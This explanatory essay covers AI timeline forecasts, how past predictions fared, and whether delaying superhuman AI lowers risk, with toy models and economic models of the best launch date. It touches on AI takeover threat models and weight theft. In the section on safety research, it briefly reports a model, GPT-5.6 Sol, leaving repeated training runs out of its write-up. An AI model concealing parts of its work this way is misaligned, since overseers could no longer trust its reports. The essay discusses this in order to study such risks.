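The date is so early because a run can only reach 1.7x this soon if its AI is already good at research. In the median surviving run, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, and further automation kept speeding up progress. Another test required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026 and gave later dates, because most of the surviving runs had been climbing even faster than from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months.

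They set several simpler methods beside the filtered model:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model, 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Extra uplift from each ECI point keeps growing | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's share of automated tasks keeps rising | late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, if software progress can sustain itself | sometime in 2027 |
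| Labour uplift reported by staff keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |

The second row is probably the most informative, because it gives 2027 without assuming any further acceleration. It assumes only that AI's taste keeps improving at its recent rate. Its two dates differ in whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its parameters. However, the methods in the table overlap heavily. Almost all of them extrapolate from the past year at Anthropic, so they would all be wrong if that year was unusual.

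When so few runs survive, filtering is especially unreliable if the model leaves out the true explanation for the surprise. The surviving runs are those with the most capable AI, because nothing else in the model could have produced 1.7x. Tadepalli thinks computing power for experiments is a likely driver of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that doesn't cover the chips researchers use for experiments. If Anthropic's staff simply had many more of those chips, the 1.7x would reflect extra hardware rather than good research taste, and February 2027 would be much too early.

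The 1.7x figure is also hard to check because little of the evidence for AI's share of the acceleration is public, as 凤凰网 points out. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can dramatically change the date.

Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in their model's parameters and structure but came to no strong conclusions. One of their leading candidates is that the model underestimates how much coding by AI just below the AC level speeds up research. If it does, the December 2025 model was wrong on the point that had moved its dates from 2027 or 2028 to 2032. The original model's large early speed-ups, which titotal had good reason to question, would then have been closer to the truth than the estimates that replaced them.

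## What forecasters expect and how well they have done

Each AI Futures Project author starts from the group's model and then adjusts for what they think it gets wrong, so the project's published dates are partly judgment. Most other forecasters don't use a model of this kind, and their dates are nearly all judgment.

### How the AI Futures dates have moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland have both published forecasts since *AI 2027* came out. Their medians were:

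| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | first half of 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | probably 2027 | probably 2027 |

The milestone changes twice, so only the three Automated Coder (AC) rows are directly comparable.

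The forecast dates moved later during 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median for the Superhuman Coder was 2030 in April 2025. The later date of 2032 was for AC, which is an easier milestone, so the forecast moved by more than two years. The main cause was the new model's lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before reaching AC.

Other forecasters were moving the same way. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, recalls that short timelines became popular across the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models. In the second half of the year, expectations shifted to later dates than before those models existed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) describes having seen good arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached only a little over two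 hours. Horizons were doubling every 135 days, compared with 185 the year before, but there had been no large jump.

The dates forecast in April 2026 were about a year and a half earlier than those forecast in December. METR's enlarged task set showed a faster trend in time horizons, and new models stayed on that trend. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an AC would need because of Opus 4.6. He and his colleagues also pointed to Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, which was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

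The forecasters gave a little weight to AI company researchers who kept predicting automated research even sooner than the forecasters did. If nobody at the companies expected an automated coder (AC) by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must be slight evidence for it. The evidence is weak because a company with thousands of employees will nearly always have a few optimists.

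In August, the authors added coding uplift and revenue to their methods, got similar answers from each, and moved their dates forward by about half a year. Halstead published a first forecast, with a median of January 2029. All three gave the AC a 10% chance of arriving by a date in the first half of 2027, but they differed by decades on how long it might take if progress was slow. In Lifland and colleagues' chart, Kokotajlo is 90% confident of an AC by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070.

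In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029. On 10 November, after METR's report on Anthropic, all the authors thought one would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's forecast changed even more. Three months earlier, his median for the AC alone was January 2030. He now expects both by the end of 2027, since a SAR has to qualify as an AC. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusions.

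A forecaster can reasonably move a date by more than two years in three months if the new evidence is surprising enough. Suppose a forecaster thought in August that there was a 15% chance of a fast world, in which a SAR arrives in 2027. If METR's findings were eight times as likely in that world as in a slower one, the odds would go from 15:85 to 120:85, which is a 59% chance. Another forecaster might also start from 15% but distrust the report because so much of its evidence is redacted, and consider the findings only three times as likely in the fast world. That forecaster's chance would rise to 35%, so the two could disagree about whether to expect a SAR in 2027 even if they agreed about everything else.

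### Other forecasts from November

Mowshowitz put the chance of a SAR in 2027 slightly below the AI Futures estimate, at less than 50% "but not so far under 50%". If nobody slowed development down, Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028.

Mowshowitz also complains that people should have changed their minds months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. This is partly right, but outside confirmation was worth waiting for because Anthropic's staff surveys were poor evidence, and in its public risk report in August the company had put the speed-up at less than double.

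Dwarkesh Patel, another podcast host, now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz. Forbes Australia (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In an interview with Patel, Christiano said that progress was on course to become very rapid very soon and that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz.

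Christiano's warning about an AI takeover can't be compared directly with a date for a SAR, because a takeover requires AI to be capable enough and its developers to fail to align or contain it. Someone could expect a SAR soon and still think a takeover unlikely.

Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but later became uncomfortable with how much people were concluding from them. METR studied only progress towards automating AI research, so the 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 depends heavily on the AI Futures Project's own assumptions about how research skill turns into general ability.

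Most forecasts made before the report gave much later dates. On 4 September 2026, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was February 2033, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. Metaculus uses its own definition of AGI, which may explain part of the gap. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* started from the premise that, if recent trends held, AI agents might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade.

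### What the companies have promised

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two internal goals: an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The first is hard to grade because "intern" is a loose standard. The agent that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do nearly all of a project's engineering but needed someone to tell it when to change direction, which would also be true of many human interns. That agent was a competitor's model, so the test doesn't show what OpenAI had built by September. The deadline for the second goal is now slightly later than the date by which the AI Futures forecasters expect a SAR.

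Anthropic has predicted what it calls "powerful AI" by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from late 2025, Greenblatt tried to make this prediction precise enough to be proved wrong, and put the chance of it coming true at about 6%. Greenblatt still gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all.

A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, since a company may announce an ambitious date to motivate staff or attract investors. But companies can direct chips and people towards their targets, which outside forecasters can't do.

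### The case that organisations will set the pace

On the same day as the AI Futures update, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) gave a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves.

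Medicine is one of their examples. AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. They also ask whether trials could be faster and still serve their purpose.

This argument is about what happens outside AI companies, so it could be entirely right even if a SAR arrived next year. A hospital can't speed up its trials tenfold just because Anthropic's researchers work ten times as fast. But an AI company can start using its own model the day it finishes training, because it has no regulator to satisfy and its staff are unusually keen to use it.

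Their other argument does affect when to expect a SAR. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and point out that most tests of research automation use checkable tasks. A SAR also has to do open-ended work, such as choosing experiments and recognising when an approach has failed, so progress on checkable tasks could make it look closer than it is.

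Time horizons also vary within software, according to rough estimates by Greenblatt. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts them at about 20 times as long on software tasks that are especially easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. Greenblatt had expected a factor of about four. Horizons seemed to be only a half to a third as long on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies as on METR's. Together, these figures imply a 40- to 60-fold difference between the tasks that are easiest to check and ordinary tasks at an AI company.

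At METR's current pace, a factor of two or three is only four to six months of progress, so a gap of that size would hardly affect the forecasts. Greenblatt didn't think the gap was growing rapidly. Naam later calculated a factor of 33 from OpenAI's figures and thinks the gap is widening. The choice between these estimates affects the forecast date more than most differences between forecasters' models do.

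AI can keep improving at open-ended work even as the gap widens. METR's staff rated the newest models' test designs well above those of a year earlier, although they still didn't find them useful. If expert reviewers start accepting agents' papers when Kapoor and colleagues repeat their tests in 2027, as planned, the case for a slow final stretch will be much weaker.

### How *AI 2027* has held up

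The *AI 2027* scenario includes many numbers, partly so that its authors could check it later. For each prediction, they calculate how fast the real world moved compared with the scenario. If a benchmark score rises by 6.5 points in a period when the scenario has it rising by 10, the pace is 65%.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%, and in July they raised it to about 75%. Their August update gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which predictions they included and how they averaged them. The averaging method also mattered in February, when averaging by category gave 58–66% and the median across individual predictions was 84%.

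The scenario was too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. It predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. It underestimated revenue, slightly at first and then by more. It initially predicted $18 billion a year for OpenAI, when the real figure was about $20 billion. For September 2026, it predicted $38 billion a year for the leading company, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

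Some grades depend on which version of the authors' prediction is used. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published. The two figures differ because the published graph contained an error.

Other predictions failed outright. In the scenario, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects in mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. The leading company also protects itself against well-resourced criminal hackers by then, a standard the authors think neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has met. Their least accurate prediction was about how much the public would be thinking about AI, although that has little to do with how fast the technology improves.

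The grade for AI's contribution to research has changed the most. In both gradings it was well behind schedule, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of 2025. By November, METR's findings implied that AI was already speeding up progress as much as the scenario had projected for five months later. Either AI's contribution rose sharply in the autumn, or it was already larger in August than the authors believed. AI's contribution matters most for estimating when a SAR will arrive, but the authors have had more trouble measuring it than anything else they grade.

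The group's new forecast puts a SAR at the end of 2027, about 13 and a half months after publication. As a rough check, if the group is as over-optimistic now as it was in April 2025, progress would run at 70–90% of the expected pace. It would then take 15 to 19 months, and a SAR would arrive between February and June 2028.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

*AI 2027* was unusual in predicting faster progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that most people had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that if they said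 something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months.

Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a panel that puts the same questions to experts, superforecasters and the public:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
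| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more.

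The least accurate forecast came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median forecast was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

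Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend of the previous year would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread gains in percentage scores. When a model goes from 2% to 4% on a benchmark, its score has doubled, and four more doublings would take it to 64%. Someone who expects each of those four steps to add two points, as the first did, would predict only 12%.

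Nearly all of these questions concern things that are easy to measure, and AI has improved fastest where answers are easy to check. On the wider economy, Todd and most other forecasters expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds they were right. The record is therefore a good reason to expect more surprises on benchmarks. It is much weaker evidence about research taste, and it is compatible with what Kapoor and colleagues expect for society as a whole.

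By August, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five well-known predictions and marked four as missed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This seems to contradict Todd, but five predictions are too few to show much, and the site deliberately picks the most prominent ones. The Ledger also counts a forecast as a miss if it hasn't come true by its deadline, while Todd considers how late it was, so a company leader whose predictions all came true a year late would score zero on the Ledger but fairly well by Todd's standard.

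Cotra's experience suggests some caution about correcting a forecast quickly. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of it falling between 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 came out with a measured horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra then decided the forecast had been much too conservative and guessed that the end-of-year horizon would be over 100 hours.

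In November, METR measured time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models, close to Cotra's original median from January. The comparison is imperfect because METR had switched to harder tasks, while Cotra's corrected forecast was about tasks like the old ones. Companies may also have unreleased models with much longer horizons. Still, on the numbers published so far, the January forecast looks better than the correction. The AI Futures forecasters made a much larger correction in November, also after a single striking result.

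### How much agreement is worth

Many of the people who predict an early SAR know each other and use the same evidence. The AI Futures Project relies on METR's measurements, and Cotra works at METR. Kokotajlo set one of his main parameters partly by deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt. In a post about Anthropic's prediction, Greenblatt thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Megan Kinniment of METR for comments or discussion. In November they were all reacting to the same report about one company.

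Statisticians have a simple formula for how much this matters. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is *r*, their average is as good as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasters. With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.6 (an invented figure, since nobody has measured it), the result is about 1.6. Adding another ninety people from the same circle would raise it only to about 1.7.

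But independence is only useful if the forecasters know the subject. The survey of 1,000 researchers was wrong by decades about mathematics. The much smaller group, which follows new models closely, did much better over the past two years. Some of that may be luck, because fast progress makes anyone who leans towards early dates look accurate. In late 2025, the group was moving its dates later.

These forecasts require judgment, because forecasters must decide how far to trust a staff survey or a redacted report and how to account for factors the model omits. In April 2025, the group's model gave December 2028 for the Superhuman Coder, but Lifland chose 2030 to allow for mistakes nobody had noticed. In August 2026, he thought that adjustment had been wise and again chose a later date than the model's, though by a smaller margin. Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an AC by January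 2030 to 60%, because 70% felt too confident.

Both assumed that unknown problems would mostly cause delays, as they do in most large projects. Three months later, METR's report suggested that the model had forecast progress that was too slow. An unknown error can make a date too late as easily as too early, so the possibility of one is a better reason to widen a forecast in both directions than to move its median later.

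## Whether a later date would lower the risk

Between August and November 2026, Lifland moved the expected date for the Automated Coder (AC) from January 2030 to 2027. That revision didn't make AI more dangerous. If 2027 is going to be a dangerous year, that was already true in August, when Lifland still expected the AC in 2030.

People who say that AI will come later can mean one of three things. They can mean that a forecast has changed. They can mean a technical delay, in which research proves harder than companies hoped, for instance because training data runs short. Or they can mean a deliberate delay, in which engineers know how to continue but a company or government holds them back. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project has proposed a deliberate delay that would put off superintelligence until 2040.

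A changed forecast affects the risk only by changing what people do. If governments relax because forecasters say 2032, and the true date is 2027, the forecast has increased the risk. An actual delay can be technical or deliberate. A technical delay holds up the leading companies and their rivals alike, and whatever caused it will probably slow the next steps too. During a deliberate delay, chips accumulate, anyone who hasn't agreed to stop keeps working, and somebody has to enforce the rules. But people who choose to wait have a reason to prepare, while people in a technical delay may not notice that there is anything to prepare for.

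A forecaster who considers arrival in 2035 safer than arrival in 2027 may only mean that a world where AI is hard to build is safer. Holding AI back until 2035 in a world where it is easy to build may not be as safe.

### A toy example

Suppose the world needs alignment methods, laws and security before it is ready for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Readiness comes at a random time, with the same chance every year and an average wait of 10 years. If the SAR arrives before the world is ready, the risk of catastrophe is 40%. If it arrives afterwards, the risk is 5%. All these numbers are invented. The overall risk is

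risk = 5% + 35% × e^(−t/10)

where t is the number of years the world has had to prepare. Arrival in 1 year gives a risk of 37%, arrival in 5 years gives 26%, and arrival in 10 years gives 18%. The benefit of waiting shrinks over time. The second year lowers the risk by three percentage points and the eleventh by just over one.

Now suppose that useful preparation can't start until a year before the SAR arrives, because researchers need nearly finished models to work on, or because politicians won't act until they have seen one. The world then gets one year to prepare, whatever the date:

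| | SAR in 1 year | SAR in 5 years | SAR in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation starts now | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| Preparation starts a year before arrival | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| The same, but preparation goes five times as fast | 26% | 26% | 26% |

In the second row, delay has no benefit. The third row assumes that preparation is much more productive with near-final models, so readiness takes two years on average instead of ten. A later date still makes no difference in that row, but a one-year pause after the near-final models exist would cut the risk from 26% to 18%. In the first row, the same reduction takes five years.

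The example also shows that new evidence about timing can raise the estimated risk without the world becoming more dangerous. Suppose that preparation starts now, and forecasters think arrival in 1 year and arrival in 10 years are equally likely. They should estimate the risk at about 27%. If new evidence makes them 80% sure of arrival in 1 year, they should raise their estimate to 33%.

### Time for safety research

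Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, concludes that the risk of an AI takeover is probably lower with the later dates, partly because there would be more safety researchers, with more money and more past work to build on. The effective altruism community, which has long supported AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, it would be two to six times as large after eight more years. Mathematics, cybersecurity and other useful fields would also advance, perhaps with help from AI about as capable as today's.

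The best objection is that much of the important research may need models that don't exist yet. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects only moderate progress before AGI, since researchers don't know which algorithms it will use. Once they have the real system, he argues, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work, which he calls a "safety windfall".

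In one of Bostrom's scenarios, safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year before AGI is available. Once AGI is available, the rate rises to 70% a year for about four months, then falls to 25% for the following year. At these rates, five years of work before AGI removes 23% of the risk, and the first 16 months of work with AGI remove 48% of what is left.

These rates are guesses, but the reasoning behind them is persuasive. In Epoch AI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol left its repeated training runs out of its write-up. Nobody could have studied that kind of concealment in 2020, because no model could run such experiments.

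Early work still affects how much researchers could achieve during those 16 months. They would need tools for examining a model's internals, people who know how to use them, and some agreement on what counts as passing a test. Forethought doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on a short timeline, because there would be too little time to start projects and train researchers. A team that began hiring only when AGI arrived would miss most of the benefit of the extra months.

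Forethought also raises an objection that applies mainly to technical delays. Today's models learn from human writing and pick up a good understanding of human values, which may make them unusually easy to align. If companies don't reach full automation until 2045, it may be because that approach failed and they had to find another. It could be much harder to teach what people want to a system trained from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft. Forethought finds this the most convincing counterargument but still thinks a later date is safer overall.

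### Time for laws and institutions

Legislatures and regulators act slowly, so more years should help them too. On Forethought's 2035 timeline, governments would have used AI at least as capable as today's for a decade. Officials might understand it better and use it to make better decisions. But AI-written propaganda could also fill public debate during that decade and make agreement harder, so Forethought only weakly expects wide adoption to help.

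A more serious problem is that politicians may need to see a capability before they act on it. If progress had stopped in 2023, legislatures would have been dealing with chatbots that made things up, and few would have spent the next ten years preparing for automated AI research. In July 2026, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. By then, Anthropic's staff had reported that AI made them four times as fast.

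A badly timed delay could make later action less likely. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude it was pointless and refuse another one when it would be useful. Loud warnings could also discredit the people who gave them if nobody heeds them and no catastrophe follows.

For institutions, the time between AI becoming capable enough to alarm people and becoming capable enough to be dangerous probably matters more than the date of either. Two years in which AI visibly did more and more of the research might help a parliament more than five years with little visible change.

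### Slower takeoff and stockpiled compute

Forethought expects a later takeoff to be slower, for two reasons. First, AI will probably automate software research before chip design or chip production, and better software can improve AI faster than better chips or new chip factories can. An early takeoff would therefore be driven mostly by software, the fastest of the three. Second, if each improvement in AI is unusually hard, takeoff would start later and progress after that would also be slower.

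Both reasons concern technical delays. A law that stops companies from training bigger models doesn't make the research harder. Meanwhile, chip factories keep running and academics may keep publishing better algorithms. Bostrom warns that when such a pause ends, the accumulated chips and algorithms could produce an explosive advance, in a world that has had less practice with weaker systems. If the pause lasted long enough, people might be able to run dangerous models on consumer hardware, where no government could control them.

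A model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026), allows a rough estimate of this. Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's estimate that the takeoff from AC to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) takes 18 months at full speed. Gan assumes that a company's computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research.

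Suppose this company stops improving its models for a year, then resumes with half of its computing power, as before. By then it has four times as many chips, so its research restarts at twice the old speed. On Gan's assumptions, the takeoff then lasts about 11 months instead of 18, so the 12-month pause delays TED-AI by only five months.

Gan proposes a different use for the same chips. After a year's wait, the company can follow its original 18-month path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which leaves the rest for safety research. The company can therefore use the stockpile to shorten the takeoff or to support more safety research, depending on what the rules allow when the pause ends. Gan assumes that the company obeys those rules, but a company that feared its rivals would have a strong reason to break them.

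Slowing down doesn't lower the risk by itself. Gan separates the danger of having a capable model in use, which adds up month by month, from the danger of each step to a stronger one. If a company takes twice as long over the same steps, it spends more months exposed to the current model and takes just as many risky steps. The delay lowers the total risk only if people use the time to make the models safer.

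### Theft and rivals

Lifland and colleagues expect that if a company trains a SAR soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe the model's weights (the numbers set by training). A rival with the weights can run the model immediately, while one with the recipe can train its own without repeating years of research. Either theft would make it harder for the leading company to slow down for safety.

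Extra years could help protect model weights from theft, because it takes a long time to build secure data centres and vet staff. But *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that it may be impossible to keep model weights from determined states without government help. A later date won't make theft any harder if governments and companies put off the security work.

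But rivals may not need to steal anything by then. One of Forethought's two authors puts China's chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country at 10% if full automation comes in 2027, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045. For the United States, the figures are 85%, 55% and 35%. The other author puts the chance that the United States reaches AGI before China at 95%, 80% and 50% for the same years. Both think a handful of people are much more likely to end up controlling nearly everything if China leads. As both acknowledge, these are unsupported guesses, but much of Forethought's case against a very late date depends on them.

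The limits are tighter for one country acting alone. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. So the leader could pause for about a year before losing its lead, or much less if a spy stole the weights in the first week.

A company that uses its lead to pause for safety work will resume development when a competitor catches up, so the pause is short but also hard to misuse. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive, although current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer, but if it exempts national security, it may move AI development into military programmes. An international ban could remove the year's limit if every country kept to it, but it would also be the hardest to lift, since development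 couldn't continue anywhere else.

Standard investment theory recommends waiting when the outcome is very uncertain. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan tries to explain why the United States and China are accelerating anyway by modelling the race as a game in which each side fears that the other will move first. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing isn't in either country's interest, because people who favour it underestimate the danger, overestimate the benefits of winning and neglect the alternatives.

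Earlier AGI isn't always riskier in these models. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) consider firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spreading the same resources over more firms puts more into speed and raises the risk. If each firm gets more resources, AGI always comes sooner, but the risk can rise or fall depending on the size of the market. It can fall because firms with more resources can put more into safety as well as speed.

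### What waiting costs

Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that a successful superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. If it would have prevented all of those deaths, a year's delay means 62 million more people die. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, that equals the expected deaths from a 0.75% chance of killing everyone. In the first row of the toy example, waiting from year 1 to year 5 lowers the risk by more than 2.5 percentage points a year, so waiting saves far more lives than it loses. In the second row, waiting doesn't lower the risk, so it only adds deaths.

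This comparison may overstate the benefits of superintelligence, because ordinary medicine or weaker AI might find some of the cures anyway. But the figure also leaves out illness and poverty, which superintelligence might relieve, so the benefits could be larger than it suggests.

A later date also leaves more time for other catastrophes before superintelligence arrives. Weaker AI could help someone engineer a pandemic, or the great powers could go to war over who gets to superintelligence first. Two Forethought researchers don't expect this to matter much, though. If AI doesn't take over and nobody seizes extreme power, one puts the chance of avoiding other catastrophes over roughly the next century at 97% if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and 95% if it arrives in 2045. The other puts it at 98.5% and 95.5%. These differences of two and three percentage points are small compared with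 the takeover risks that many AI safety researchers have in mind.

A temporary pause might also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Each generation of leaders could sensibly prefer to wait a little longer and leave the launch to its successors. Competition makes this unlikely today, but it could happen under a single world authority, which would have no competitors.

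Spending more on safety could provide some of the benefit of a later date. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk in most of the cases considered, even if future generations are given no weight. In the toy example, more spending would make the readiness date earlier without delaying the SAR, so nobody would have to wait longer for cures. It can't replace extra time completely, because new researchers take years to train.

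### Formal models of the best date

Bostrom's simplest timing model weighs the deaths that come with waiting against the danger of launching too soon. Before AGI, people have a 2.5% chance of dying each year (m₀), which gives them 40 more years on average. After a successful launch, better medicine cuts this to 0.07% (m₁), or 1,400 years. Launching today would kill everyone with probability p₀, and safety work shrinks that probability at a continuous rate r. People alive now can expect the longest lives if the launch comes after

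t = (1/r) × ln(p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

years, or immediately if the result is negative. Some of the waiting times listed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are below. The last column, which follows from the formula, gives the risk that remains at launch in the cases where it is worth waiting.

| Remaining risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | Risk at launch after the wait |
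|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

The risk at launch depends on how fast safety research is progressing, not on the risk today, because people should wait only while the danger removed by another year of research outweighs the deaths caused by the delay. The wait should be short if research is very slow, since waiting achieves little, or very fast, since the risk soon falls far enough. The longest waits come when progress is slow but steady and the risk is high.

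In the version of Bostrom's model with a safety windfall, it is usually best to pause for a few months to a few years after AGI becomes available. In many cases people are also better off reaching AGI sooner, because they get the windfall sooner.

These results depend on counting only people who are alive now. Bostrom deliberately sets future generations aside, and in the comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he declines to endorse that as the right stance overall. Suppose instead that only humanity's survival counts, and that other causes have a 0.1% chance of ending it each year. If the risk from AI is 50% today and safety work removes 10% of it a year, the same method gives a wait of about 38 years instead of 9.4, even though the assumptions about AI are the same.

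In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) uses economic models to study when society should continue the rapid progress of AI and when it should stop. In one model, AI speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and society chooses how long to use it.

As a simplified illustration, suppose that AI makes everyone 10% richer each year, with a 1% yearly chance of extinction, and that people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. Another year of AI gains them 10% of a year's consumption, and the added risk is as bad for them as losing 6%, so they should continue. As they get richer, though, they value extra money less and staying alive more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

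How long society should use AI before stopping depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to people as they get richer. If doubling someone's income is always worth the same to them, however rich they are (logarithmic utility), society should use AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), society should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%.

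*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches an even more cautious conclusion. Its ideal planner, given realistic risk aversion, would nearly always avoid building transformative AI unless it was almost completely safe. In Bostrom's simplest comparison, however, launching now is better than never launching as long as the chance of extinction is below 97%. The results differ mainly because they assume different benefits from AI. Extra goods, such as a tenth car, add little to a person's life, but another century of good health might add as much as the first. According to Bostrom, the tolerable risk in Jones's work also rises greatly once AI can lower death rates.

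In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), society can only choose between using AI and stopping. Houlden's extension added the option of pausing while safety improves. Houlden later found an error in the code behind the results on pauses, and the corrected version shows that a pause is worthwhile in some cases. That reversal is a reason to be careful with precise waiting times from any of these models.

Gan's model is the closest to the choice that governments might face in 2027. In it, the company has a year before a rival catches up and a limit on monthly risk close to the 1% that AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses as an example. Once it has an AC, the company spends a year only on safety research, then follows its original path while still putting all its spare computing power into safety. The chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the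 value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have had in the first two.

The result depends largely on an assumption about how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan derives the assumption from the AI Futures Project's judgment that careful regulation, with about a year's delay, would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan takes this to imply that each month of safety research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later danger. The 8% outcome would still hold if research were only 69% as productive as assumed. If it were less than 57% as productive, no plan could meet both the risk limit and the one-year deadline.

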